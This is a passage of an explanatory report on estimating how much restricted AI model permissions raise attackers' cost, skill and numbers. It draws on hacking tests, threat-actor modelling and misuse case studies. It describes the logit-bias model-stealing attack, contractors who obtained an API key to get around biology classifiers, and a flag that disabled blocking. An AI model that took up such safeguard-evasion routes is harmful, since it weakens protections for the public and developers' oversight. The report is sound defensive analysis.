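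| All groups use their models badly | Unclear |

Zhang and colleagues' novices show how large the loss can be. On a molecular biology test, assisted novices averaged 25.3%, while the best language model alone scored 49.2%, so copying its answers would have nearly doubled their score. In the laboratory trial, 40% of participants with language models never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their work. Neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, so encouraging more use might not have helped.

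Whether to correct for participants' poor use of AI depends on the attacker. A trial participant who uses AI poorly may represent a hurried amateur well, but not someone who spends months learning what works. Testers can also run the model alone, with the best prompts and tools they can devise. If it does much better alone than participants do with its help, the human result probably understates what a patient attacker could achieve on tasks that need only a computer.

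## Measuring the change in attacker cost and skill

A success rate doesn't measure the time and resources each success took. Suppose a team of specialists can break into a certain kind of network in 90% of attempts, whether or not it can fine-tune a hosted model. The work takes three months without fine-tuning and a week with it. The uplift in success rate is zero, but the team can now attack a dozen networks in the time one used to take. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial found a mild version of this effect. Participants with language models grew cells sooner, but the number who succeeded did not clearly rise.

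Tests with generous budgets are especially likely to miss changes in attacker cost and skill. OpenAI's gpt-oss study assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. That was appropriate for finding the worst case, but it could not show what someone with $5,000 could do.

### What an attack costs

An attack path is one way of carrying out an attack from start to finish. It takes money, time, expertise and equipment, and carries a risk of detection. The simplest way to combine these into a single cost is to put a price on each. The invented figures below are for a small group with and without fine-tuning access.

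| Part of the cost | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Software, services and computing | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Expert work at $100 an hour | $40,000 (400 hours) | $6,000 (60 hours) |
| Equipment | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| Detection: a 5% chance of losing $100,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $15,000 |

Most of the saving is in expert work, which combines time and expertise. A developer that hosts the model can reduce this saving by logging and monitoring what users do. If monitoring raised the chance of detection from 5% to 20%, the path with fine-tuning would cost the attacker $30,000.

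A single cost total can hide requirements that money can't meet. A group with $60,000 may not know an expert it would dare to hire, and a path that takes a year is useless to an attacker who must act sooner. The analyst should therefore list each requirement alongside the total, and count a path as available to an attacker only if the attacker can meet all of them.

An attacker's cost also includes failed attempts. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an attacker who keeps trying spends an average of *c*/*p* per success. A $200 attempt that works 10% of the time therefore costs $2,000 per success, while a $1,000 attempt that works 80% of the time costs $1,250.

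Published prices are often per attempt, whether or not the attempt succeeds. For example, AISI estimated in July that a run by GLM-5.2 on a simulated company network cost $46. In AISI's tests, the model typically stalled at around step 11 of 32, so the $46 covered only about a third of the steps.

### The skill floor

The skill floor is the least expertise an attacker needs for an attack path to work. This definition needs a minimum success rate, since a beginner might succeed by luck once in ten thousand attempts. The invented results below use experience bands that AISI applies to its hacking tasks.

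| Attacker's cybersecurity experience | Success without fine-tuning | Success with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Technical background only | 0% | 2% |
| 1 to 3 years | 1% | 12% |
| 3 to 10 years | 15% | 18% |
| More than 10 years | 40% | 41% |

With a threshold of 10%, fine-tuning lowers the skill floor from the 3-to-10-year band to the 1-to-3-year band. A developer that tested only its best hackers would measure an uplift of 1 percentage point and miss this drop. If 1,000 people in the population of concern have at least three years' experience and another 5,000 have one to three, fine-tuning raises the number who are skilled enough from 1,000 to 6,000.

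Testing models alone gives only indirect evidence about the minimum skill an attacker needs. AISI found that the best models could do apprentice-level hacking tasks in 2023 and, in 2025, tasks that typically need more than ten years' experience. But a beginner with an expert model still has to set it up, give it a sensible target and notice when it has gone wrong. This is getting easier as models work for longer without help, and trials with people from each skill band are needed to measure how much skill it still requires.

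### From cost to the number of attackers

A lower cost can increase risk by letting more people attempt an attack, or by letting the same people attempt it more often. For the first effect, the analyst needs an assumption about how many people can afford each price. Suppose that the number is inversely proportional to the cost. If the cheapest path falls from $60,000 to $15,000, then

60,000 / 15,000 = 4

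times as many actors can attempt the attack. If 10 groups could pay before, 40 can pay now. With one attempt each and an unchanged chance of success and harm per attack, expected harm also rises fourfold.

Inverse proportionality is convenient, but nobody has measured it for the people who would misuse a model. A more general version is

*N*(with) / *N*(without) = (*c*(without) / *c*(with))^*k*,

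where *N* is the number of actors able to pay, *c* is the cost of the cheapest path, and *k* describes how quickly that number grows as the price falls.

| *k* | Meaning | Actors able to pay after a fall from $60,000 to $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Price keeps nobody out | No change |
| ½ | Price matters a little | 2 times as many |
| 1 | Inverse proportionality | 4 times as many |
| 2 | Many more actors have small budgets than large ones | 16 times as many |

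So the same saving could leave the number of attackers unchanged or multiply it by 16. An estimate should give the result for several values of *k* unless there is evidence for one of them. Real budgets may also cluster. If every group of interest has either $5,000 or $1 million, a fall in cost from $60,000 to $15,000 adds no attackers.

A single value of *k* also can't hold at every price. Inverse proportionality implies that an attack costing $1 would have 60,000 times as many potential attackers as one costing $60,000. Once the price is low enough that nearly everyone who wants to carry out the attack can afford it, further cuts add almost no one. How many people want to carry it out is a separate question that depends on the classes of threat actor.

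The second effect applies to attackers who could already afford an attempt. A group with $60,000 can make one attempt at the old price and four at the new one. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the group's chance of succeeding at least once rises from 10% to about 34%.

#### The price of the open alternative

The example so far assumes that the attacker's cheapest alternative costs $60,000. If the attacker can already reach the same goal with an open-weight model for $15,000, they will use that model when refused fine-tuning. Each cost term is therefore the attacker's lowest available cost, including baseline options such as open-weight models.

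| Cheapest path using open tools | Cheapest path without fine-tuning | Cheapest path with fine-tuning | Increase in actors if *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $60,000 | $15,000 | 4 times |
| $30,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 | 2 times |
| $15,000 | $15,000 | $15,000 | None |

In the last row the effect disappears, provided that the open path requires no more skill and that using both models together saves nothing.

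Open models can already be cheaper for tasks they are able to do. In July, AISI compared costs on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, so differences in success rate did not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about 45 times less. New permissions on either Claude model would be unlikely to reduce costs for an attacker who needs only tasks like these and can get the open model running. These figures use advertised prices, and running the open model privately might cost more.

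### The price of two interface features

The clearest historical example of putting a price on an interface feature comes from research on stealing a model's details. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary paying customers could work out some internal details of commercial models. The attack used log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that lets the user raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens before the model picks one.

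With OpenAI's permission, the researchers measured the width of five of its models. Width is the length of the internal list of numbers from which a model computes its token scores, and it often correlates with the model's total size, which companies tend to keep secret. The researchers also recovered the final layer of two models almost exactly, up to a mathematical transformation they could not determine. For the larger models, they measured only the width and estimated the cost of recovering the final layer, to protect the weights.

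| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. Carlini and colleagues had warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. One defence the paper proposes is to let customers use either feature but not both in the same query. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with the `echo` option.

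The paper estimates that the attack is ten times cheaper with both logit bias and log-probabilities. Separating them would therefore raise the cost of finding the width of gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 from $800 to about $8,000. An attacker with only logit bias could still recover the scores, but the best method for doing so was slightly less precise and needed 3.7 queries per score instead of 0.25, about 15 times as many. A test that recorded only whether the attack succeeded could have shown no uplift from log-probabilities.

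The features were also complements. Every method in the paper needed logit bias, so log-probabilities made this attack cheaper only for customers who also had logit bias.

A tenfold increase would hardly have deterred a rival AI company, since it would have added only $7,200 to the cost. The number of queries is probably a bigger obstacle, because services limit how fast customers can send them and more queries give the provider more chances to notice the attack. The potential harm was also small. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to the rest of the model.

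Access has since narrowed. OpenAI had deprecated ada and babbage by the time of publication, and its reasoning models do not return log-probabilities, which rules out the cheap version of the attack on those models. No one seems to have published a price for the same attack on a current model, so the dollar figures should not be used in an estimate made today.

### Cost at each stage of an attack

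Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes judging AI hacking ability by its effect on the attacker's costs throughout an attack. It argues that the main danger is a sharp fall in the cost of stages that used to be slow, expensive or dependent on rare expertise. For example, an expert can take months to find a previously unknown software flaw. Such high costs have limited complex attacks to well-funded groups.

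The framework divides an attack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's goal once inside. DeepMind's researchers borrowed the idea of a basket of typical purchases, which statisticians use to measure inflation, and assembled a basket of typical attacks, drawing on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The basket contains seven types of attack, including phishing, malware and attacks on unknown flaws.

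Analysts then look for bottlenecks, the stages attackers find hardest. Rodriguez and colleagues used timelines of past break-ins and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage, acknowledging that these estimates are subjective. For each bottleneck, testers measure how long the AI takes compared with a person or ordinary tools, how reliably it succeeds, how much expertise the user needs, and how easily it can repeat the task against many targets. The results contribute to the model's "cost differential score."

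A small calculation shows why bottlenecks matter. Suppose that, of the $60,000 path, finding a flaw accounts for $48,000 and everything else for $12,000. An affordance that makes finding flaws 16 times cheaper brings the total down to

$48,000 / 16 + $12,000 = $15,000.

Another affordance that made everything else free would still leave the attacker paying $48,000. A developer that tested only the cheap stages could report a large saving that hardly changed who could afford the attack.

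Splitting the cost by stage also shows how much an attacker could save by combining models. Suppose finding the flaw costs $3,000 with a fine-tuned hosted model and $12,000 with an open-weight model, while the rest of the attack costs $12,000 with the fine-tuned model and $3,000 with the open-weight one. An attacker who uses each model for its cheaper stage pays $6,000, instead of $15,000 with either model alone. Comparing only the two $15,000 totals would miss this saving from fine-tuning. If *k* = 1, the lower cost makes the attack affordable to 2.5 times as many actors.

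In the framework's first results, which are now out of date, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges. It did best at avoiding detection and attribution, with a 40% success rate, and worst at exploiting flaws, with about 6%. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at larger scale. The tasks were chosen for their relevance to attacker cost, but converting the success rates into dollars would have required further assumptions.

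Models have since become much better at the work Gemini failed at. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the highest category. As one bottleneck eases, another stage makes up more of the remaining cost, so analysts have to repeat the bottleneck analysis as well as the tests.

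The framework scores whole models, but a developer could use it to assess a single permission by running each stage's tests both with and without that permission.

### Current costs on a hardened network

The most recent public prices come from Zero Energy, the hardened simulated network that AISI described in December 2026. AISI spent five months designing and building it with help from the security firm SpecterOps (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Unlike earlier AISI networks, it had no deliberate weak path, so the models had to find a way in that nobody had planned.

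| Model | Runs that broke in | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success to price | No success to time |

The fastest run, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. Every completed run by the two Astra models succeeded, so these figures don't need the adjustment for failures that the July prices needed.

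AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out. The $168 therefore covers model usage under favourable conditions. A real attacker would also have to get access to a model without safeguards, choose a target, perhaps gain a first foothold, and risk getting caught. The models worked without human help once they were running, but specialists ran the test, so it does not establish the minimum skill an attacker would need.

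A computing bill this small is unlikely to stop an attacker. Cutting it from $168 to $84 would bring in very few additional people, so *k* is probably close to zero for this part of the cost. The price of obtaining access, the skill needed to use it and the risk of detection matter more, and a developer can influence all three.

### Why comparing models does not price a permission

The difference between $429 and $168 is between two models, both tested without safeguards, so it does not measure the value of access. AISI warns in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the results do not reflect performance with safeguards engaged. To measure the effect of switching the safeguards off, a tester would have to run GPT-6.2 Astra on the same network with them on.

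OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to get past its cyber safeguards, and that GPT-5.6 Sol refuses 59%. If refusals were independent, an attacker would need on average about 12 tries to get one answer from Astra and between 2 and 3 from Sol. But the model may refuse every version of the same request, and repeated attempts may get the account banned. Breaking into a network also takes many requests in a row. The refusal rate therefore can't show whether the safeguards would raise the attacker's cost a little or make the attack impossible.

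An analyst comparing models can also mistake the effect of the surrounding software for that of the model. The consultancy Booz Allen tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work, then closed the gap. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) concludes that the unit of risk is increasingly the whole system of model, harness, tools and autonomy. An analyst who treated the original ranking as the value of access to Claude Mythos would have credited the model with an advantage that attackers could get cheaply by adding a harness to another model.

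The analyst should also measure what the same task costs with the best open alternative. AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Claude Mythos 5 on three other networks, did not complete the institute's hardest network. If the alternative fails at every budget tested, the analyst cannot calculate a cost ratio and should instead report the change in success and the amount spent on the alternative's failed attempts.

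An on/off test of the safeguards, with the same harness throughout, could price the permission. Suppose 12 runs with safeguards on cost $400 each and three succeed. The cost per success is

(12 × $400) / 3 = $1,600.

If all 12 runs with safeguards off succeed at $200 each, switching off the safeguards cuts the cost per success by a factor of eight. If an open-weight model can do the same job for $500 per success, the relevant reduction is from $500 to $200, a factor of 2.5. Repeating the test with operators from each experience band would show whether the permission also lowers the minimum skill an attacker needs.

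## Modelling who would misuse the access

Raising the cost of a successful attack from $200 to $1,600 might stop a teenager but would hardly affect an intelligence service. A developer therefore needs to estimate uplift separately for each kind of attacker who might get the access, and roughly how many of each there are. In the examples below, people who can already query a hosted model with its cyber and biology filters on are given access to it with those filters off.

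### Six kinds of attacker

A threat-actor model can be a table with a row for each class of actor. These entries are examples, which a developer would replace with ones based on its own evidence.

| Threat actor | Motive | Skill | Money | Route to the access | Next-best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice | Grievance, notoriety, petty fraud | Little | Up to a few thousand dollars | A weakly vetted programme | An open-weight model that someone else has modified |
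| Small trained group | Ideology or profit | A relevant degree or a few years' work | Tens or hundreds of thousands | A genuine-looking professional application | An open-weight model it tunes itself |
| Organised criminals | Profit | Mixed, and they can hire more | Millions | Bought accounts, front companies | Open models, criminal tools, hired specialists |
| State | Espionage, sabotage, weapons | High | Almost unlimited | Recruits, front companies | Its own specialists and models |
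| Insider | Money, resentment, coercion | Knows the system well | Needs little | Already has it | An ordinary account or an open model |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | Any of the above | Enough to steal or buy a key | The price of a key | A legitimate holder's account | Another stolen key, or an open model |

Insiders and credential thieves are defined by how they get in, and they may work for a gang or a state, so the analyst should count each attacker in only one row.

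The baseline for each row is the next-best option, which was already good for skilled hackers by late 2026. Johnson (2026), in *Apereo hacks show how hard an experienced hacker can go*, reports research by the security company CrowdStrike on one experienced hacker who used open-source AI tools to breach three organisations in five days. Human feedback improved the attacks each time, so the case is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the same tools.

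### Who gains from the same permission

The same permission can help a novice a lot and a state not at all, or the reverse, depending on the goal. The figures below are invented.

| Attacker and goal | Success with filters on | Success with filters off | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice, known weapon | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1 point |
| State, known weapon | 90% | 90% | None |
| Novice, novel weapon | 0% | 0% | None |
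| State, novel weapon | 5% | 8% | 3 points |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes a similar assumption. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Anthropic presumes that AI makes little difference to a well-resourced group seeking known chemical or biological weapons, because such a group could already make them, but that AI could help even that group with novel ones. Mowshowitz mostly rejects the distinction, arguing that calling a group well-resourced amounts to saying it can already do the work, and that making the work much easier would still matter. A comparison of success rates would miss that change if the group succeeded just as often without AI.

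Evidence from hacking also suggests that states may gain from access to a model. Anthropic's threat intelligence report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an espionage operation that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They used Claude to automate much of the work, including rebuilding their malware whenever security products detected it. A state service could presumably have paid people to do this, but it used an American company's hosted model despite the risk of exposure. This suggests that the model saved it a good deal of labour. How much labour an open-weight model would have saved is unknown.

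An estimate of misuse risk also needs a number for motive. For novel biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic puts the chance that each threat actor makes an attempt at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance per decade that someone then uses or accidentally releases the weapon at 5% to 20%. Multiplying these gives a range of 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates that Mowshowitz quotes are ten times higher, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, so the calculation seems to assume about ten actors. If AI brought another ten groups up to the necessary level, the total would roughly double even if no one's motives changed. Mowshowitz also thinks that 1% to 10% is too low for large states that believe they could succeed.

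### From the public to the access holders

The people who hold a restricted permission either applied and passed vetting or stole someone else's access. The estimate should therefore start from the share of these people who would misuse the model, rather than the share of the general public who would.

Let *m* be the share of applicants who are malicious, *f* the chance that vetting passes a malicious applicant, and *h* the chance that it passes an honest one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved holder is malicious is

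*mf* / [*mf* + (1 − *m*)*h*].

Suppose 1 in 1,000 applicants is malicious, and vetting passes 20% of malicious applicants and 90% of honest ones. About 1 in 4,500 people granted access is then malicious, so vetting has reduced the malicious share by a factor of about 4.5.

A small programme with valuable access may attract a worse mix of applicants. An honest biologist applies only if the filters get in the way of her work and the forms are worth her time, while someone planning an attack has a strong reason to persist. If 1 in 50 applicants is malicious, about 1 in 220 holders is malicious after the same vetting, so a programme with 200 holders has 0.9 malicious holders on average. If 1 in 100,000 members of the public is malicious, a developer that applied the public's rate to those 200 holders would estimate 0.002 instead.

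Determined applicants can also borrow an identity and try repeatedly. Kapko (2026), in *Defense contractor pleads guilty to aiding North Korean remote worker scheme*, reports that an American let the scheme use his name and top secret clearance to apply for almost 100 jobs in a year. The scheme had limited success, but if each of 100 applications has an independent 2% chance, there is an 87% chance that at least one succeeds. The analyst should therefore estimate *f* per applicant rather than per application. The analyst should also estimate it separately for each class, because a state can supply a real person with real credentials and a novice usually cannot.

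Professional standing is weak evidence of good intentions. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This wording doesn't establish whether the scientists meant any harm, but a check that applicants were working scientists might well have let them through.

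Vetting applicants does not prevent credential theft. If 1% of the 200 holders lose control of their credentials each year, two outsiders gain access, which is more than the 0.9 malicious people who passed the vetting. Credentials for ordinary access are stolen too. Anthropic's September report describes how suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters stole a company's AI keys and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

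### How logging and revocation limit attempts

Vetting affects how many malicious people get access, while logging affects how many attempts each of them can make. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and, independently, alerts the developer with probability *d*, and that the developer then revokes access. An attacker who keeps going gets 1/*d* attempts on average, and the chance of succeeding before losing access is

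*p* / (*p* + *d* − *pd*).

With *p* at 2% and *d* at 20%, the attacker gets five attempts on average and has a 9.3% chance of success. With no logging, 50 attempts would give a 63.6% chance.

Delay in acting on an alert weakens this protection. If the attacker can make ten more attempts before anyone responds, the chance of success rises from 9.3% to about 26%. If staff read the log only once a month, an attacker who needs a week may finish before anyone sees the alert.

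An attacker who loses the account may switch to an open-weight model or open another account. An attacker who switches can keep making attempts, but without the uplift from the revoked access. If the attacker opens another account, the per-account count of attempts starts again, so the estimate should use the number of attempts per attacker instead.

### The contractors who had no biology filters

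Anthropic has disclosed that it left a large group of people with model access out of its risk assessment. AI companies pay contractors, usually through outside vendors, to converse with models and rate the replies, and they use the results in training. According to The Next Web's account of the August report, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access, and the vast majority of them could hold open-ended conversations. The group produced about 133 million exchanges, an average of about 2,660 per person.

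The cause was a flag intended only for internal use, which disabled both blocking and logging. No review system received traffic sent with that flag, so the only way to find misuse was to search the raw transcripts.

The vendors did the vetting, and Anthropic found that many of them "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is its label for attackers who want known weapons rather than novel ones. Anthropic also judged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at a vendor, for example as a red-teamer (someone who tests a model by trying to make it misbehave). In the notation above, *f* was high for many vendors and *d* was close to zero.

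#### What the review found

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message that people sent during those eleven months for harmful biological content. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams working on the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff then read the other 62 and a random sample of 30 from the red-teaming exercises. None showed clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use, meaning the information could be used for either legitimate research or a weapon.

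This is useful evidence about actual misuse because the scan covered all the traffic. Its strength depends on what share of misusers the scan would catch. If the scan would catch a fraction *r* of misusers and it catches none, the upper 95% limit on the expected number of misusers is about 3/*r*. That limit is 3 of the 50,000 people if the scan would catch every misuser, 6 if it would catch half, and 30 if it would catch a tenth. Someone who split a dangerous project into ordinary-looking questions might be hard to catch.

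The red-teaming transcripts are the weakest part of the review, because harmful requests look normal there and Anthropic thought an attacker could have been hired as a red-teamer. If the 30 transcripts came from the 378 that the scan had flagged, the sample would have had about a 5% chance of containing no misuse even if 34 of the 378 were misuse.

Large scans can also miss whole sets of transcripts. In a separate review of incidents during hacking tests, Anthropic (2026) scanned about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents, and later learned that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. It then extended the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. That review looked for misbehaviour by the model, but a search for human misuse can miss data in the same way.

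#### Why the February rating changed

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. Mowshowitz agrees that long interactions are probably more dangerous, but points out that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, and a short exchange could solve them.

Even so, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. The original assessment, in its February *Risk Report* (2026), came out while the gap was still open and "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were other gaps of this kind it didn't know about.

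Revising the rating was consistent with finding no misuse, because risk depends on what could have happened. If a laboratory's staff learn that its door was unlocked for a year and find nothing missing, they know that there was probably no theft, but also that theft had been more likely all year than they had believed. In this case, a harm too rare to appear among 50,000 people could still have been severe enough to matter.

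The result would also be a poor forecast for an announced programme. Contractors may not have known that the filters were off, in which case few people would have taken the job for that reason. If a developer advertised filter-free access, the share of malicious applicants could be much higher. A new programme would probably also offer more capable models.

Good capability tests would not have prevented this error. Anthropic could have measured exactly how much the classifiers reduced an attacker's chance of success and still been wrong about how many people were subject to them. A developer can look for such gaps by listing every route to the model and testing each with a harmless request that the classifiers should block.

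The August report describes another failure on the same platforms. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, with no blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes, so nearly all of the exposure came from slow detection rather than slow revocation. Mowshowitz concludes that if somebody claimed to have beaten the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had gone around them rather than found a prompt that fooled them.

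### Observed misuse as evidence

Developers also have records of people they have caught misusing their models. Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than without it, judged by speed, scale and depth.

| Measure | Example from the report | Part of an estimate it can inform |
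|---|---|---|
| Speed | An intruder went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours | Time and labour cost |
| Scale | A breach of one software provider led to data from roughly 200 of its customers | Attempts and harm per attack |
| Depth | AI handled work inside the victim's systems as well as the preparation | Skill floor and chance of success |

Real cases avoid the main weakness of laboratory proxies because the targets and attackers are genuine. Analysts can also use them to correct the threat-actor table. For example, a hacktivist with stolen API keys, several criminals and a state espionage operator each ran campaigns against many victims. Anthropic says such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is evidence that the minimum skill required has fallen.

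But the cases have no control group. Nobody can rerun the three-hour intrusion with the same attacker and no Claude, so investigators have to judge what would have happened without AI. Their baseline is also what attackers could do before AI, which leaves out the best open alternative. Anthropic notes that publicly available agent frameworks now reproduce much of the software that earlier attackers had built around its models. The cases also show the effect of whole models, not of any single permission.

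#### Who gets caught

Detected cases are a biased sample because some attackers are easier to catch than others. Suppose 900 novices and 100 experts misuse a service, and monitoring detects half the novices but only 5% of the experts. The developer sees 450 novices and 5 experts, so experts make up about 1% of detected cases even though they are 10% of the misusers.

Choosing which cases to study adds more bias. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only banned accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so the sample could miss attackers who were caught but left few traces. For the September report, Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, which it says "aren't typical misuse", so they probably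 overstate how much the average misuser achieves.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Among the 832 accounts, the share that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Attackers may have become more dangerous, as Anthropic believes, but better detection of dangerous attackers would also raise the share.

Detected accounts are also difficult to sort into threat-actor classes. In Anthropic's data, the least skilled actors used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so the number of techniques is a weak indicator of who is behind an account. Risk level did not correlate with whether the actor used a chat window, an API or a coding tool. The software that actors had built to chain the stages of an attack together better distinguished those who were higher-risk.

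A count of zero needs the same care, because a permission that nobody has yet held will always have no observed misuse. Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Claude Fable or Mythos models. Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce these models' ability to do harmful cyber tasks, which may explain this. Another possible explanation is that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for less than three months when the reporting period ended, and Mythos 5 only to a small group.

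A developer can partly correct for missed cases with a separate source, such as tips from outside. Suppose outsiders report 20 cases of misuse and the developer's monitoring had already caught 5 of them. That suggests a detection rate of about 25%, so 100 detected cases would imply roughly 400 in all. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking some animals and checking what share of a later catch is marked. The method assumes that monitoring is as likely to catch the cases outsiders report as it is to catch the rest. Careful attackers probably escape the notice of both monitoring and outsiders, which would make 400 too low.

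## Combining the parts into one estimate

To turn a success rate into expected harm, an analyst also needs to know how many people will try, how often, and how much damage each success does. The standard decomposition multiplies these factors together:

expected harm per year = *N* × *A* × *p* × *h*.

*N* is the number of threat actors, *A* the attempts each makes in a year, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* the average harm per success. The uplift from an affordance is the product with the affordance minus the product without it:

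*U* = *N*₁*A*₁*p*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*A*₀*p*₀*h*₀.

The analyst has to multiply before subtracting, because an affordance can change all four factors at once. The figures below are invented.

| | Without the affordance | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actors | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts each per year | 2 | 3 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million |
| Expected harm per year | $1 million | $2.38 million |

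The uplift is $1.38 million a year. Changing one factor at a time and adding the four increases would give only $1 million, because the changes multiply each other. For instance, the two extra actors also make three attempts each instead of two.

If an affordance helps with several kinds of attack, the analyst does this calculation for each and adds the results. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for whole models, then multiplies the sum by a number for how widely the developer has released the model. This multiplier is 1 for public API access and less than 1 for access limited to trusted users, and it can be more than 1 for open weights. The paper describes all its parameter values, including these multipliers, as illustrative.

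### Two attempts to fill in the factors

Two companion papers from December 2025, led by researchers at SaferAI, show how much work the four factors take. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* sets out a six-step procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to hacking. Both papers measure the risk added by AI as a whole rather than by a single permission.

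The first step is to choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a method. The researchers kept nine of about 560 possible combinations, ranging from an amateur sending fraudulent emails to a leading state stealing weapons designs. They favoured attacks that were historically common, realistic and likely to benefit from AI.

They then split each scenario into the four factors. Because the chance of success is the hardest factor to estimate as a whole, they divided it into stages taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so its chance of success is the product of each stage's chance of success, given that the previous stage worked.

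The third step is a baseline in which attackers get no real benefit from AI. For ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people, Murray and colleagues arrived at

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million = $102 million a year.

The researchers took the inputs from industry surveys, police records and news reports, and an outside expert reviewed them. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.

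The risk indicators come next. These are measurements of an AI system that might predict how much it helps attackers. Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, Cybench (40 hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software flaws).

The fifth step, expert elicitation, links the benchmarks to the factors. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, the experts estimated what its value would be if the attackers had an AI able to solve every benchmark task up to a certain difficulty. They gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. After discussing one another's reasons, they estimated again. The ransomware scenario alone required 50 such estimates from each expert, so the researchers used human experts for that scenario only. For the other eight scenarios, they had Claude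 Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts.

The last step is a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. After many thousands of repetitions, the results show how likely each level of total harm is, given the experts' beliefs.

#### What the models found

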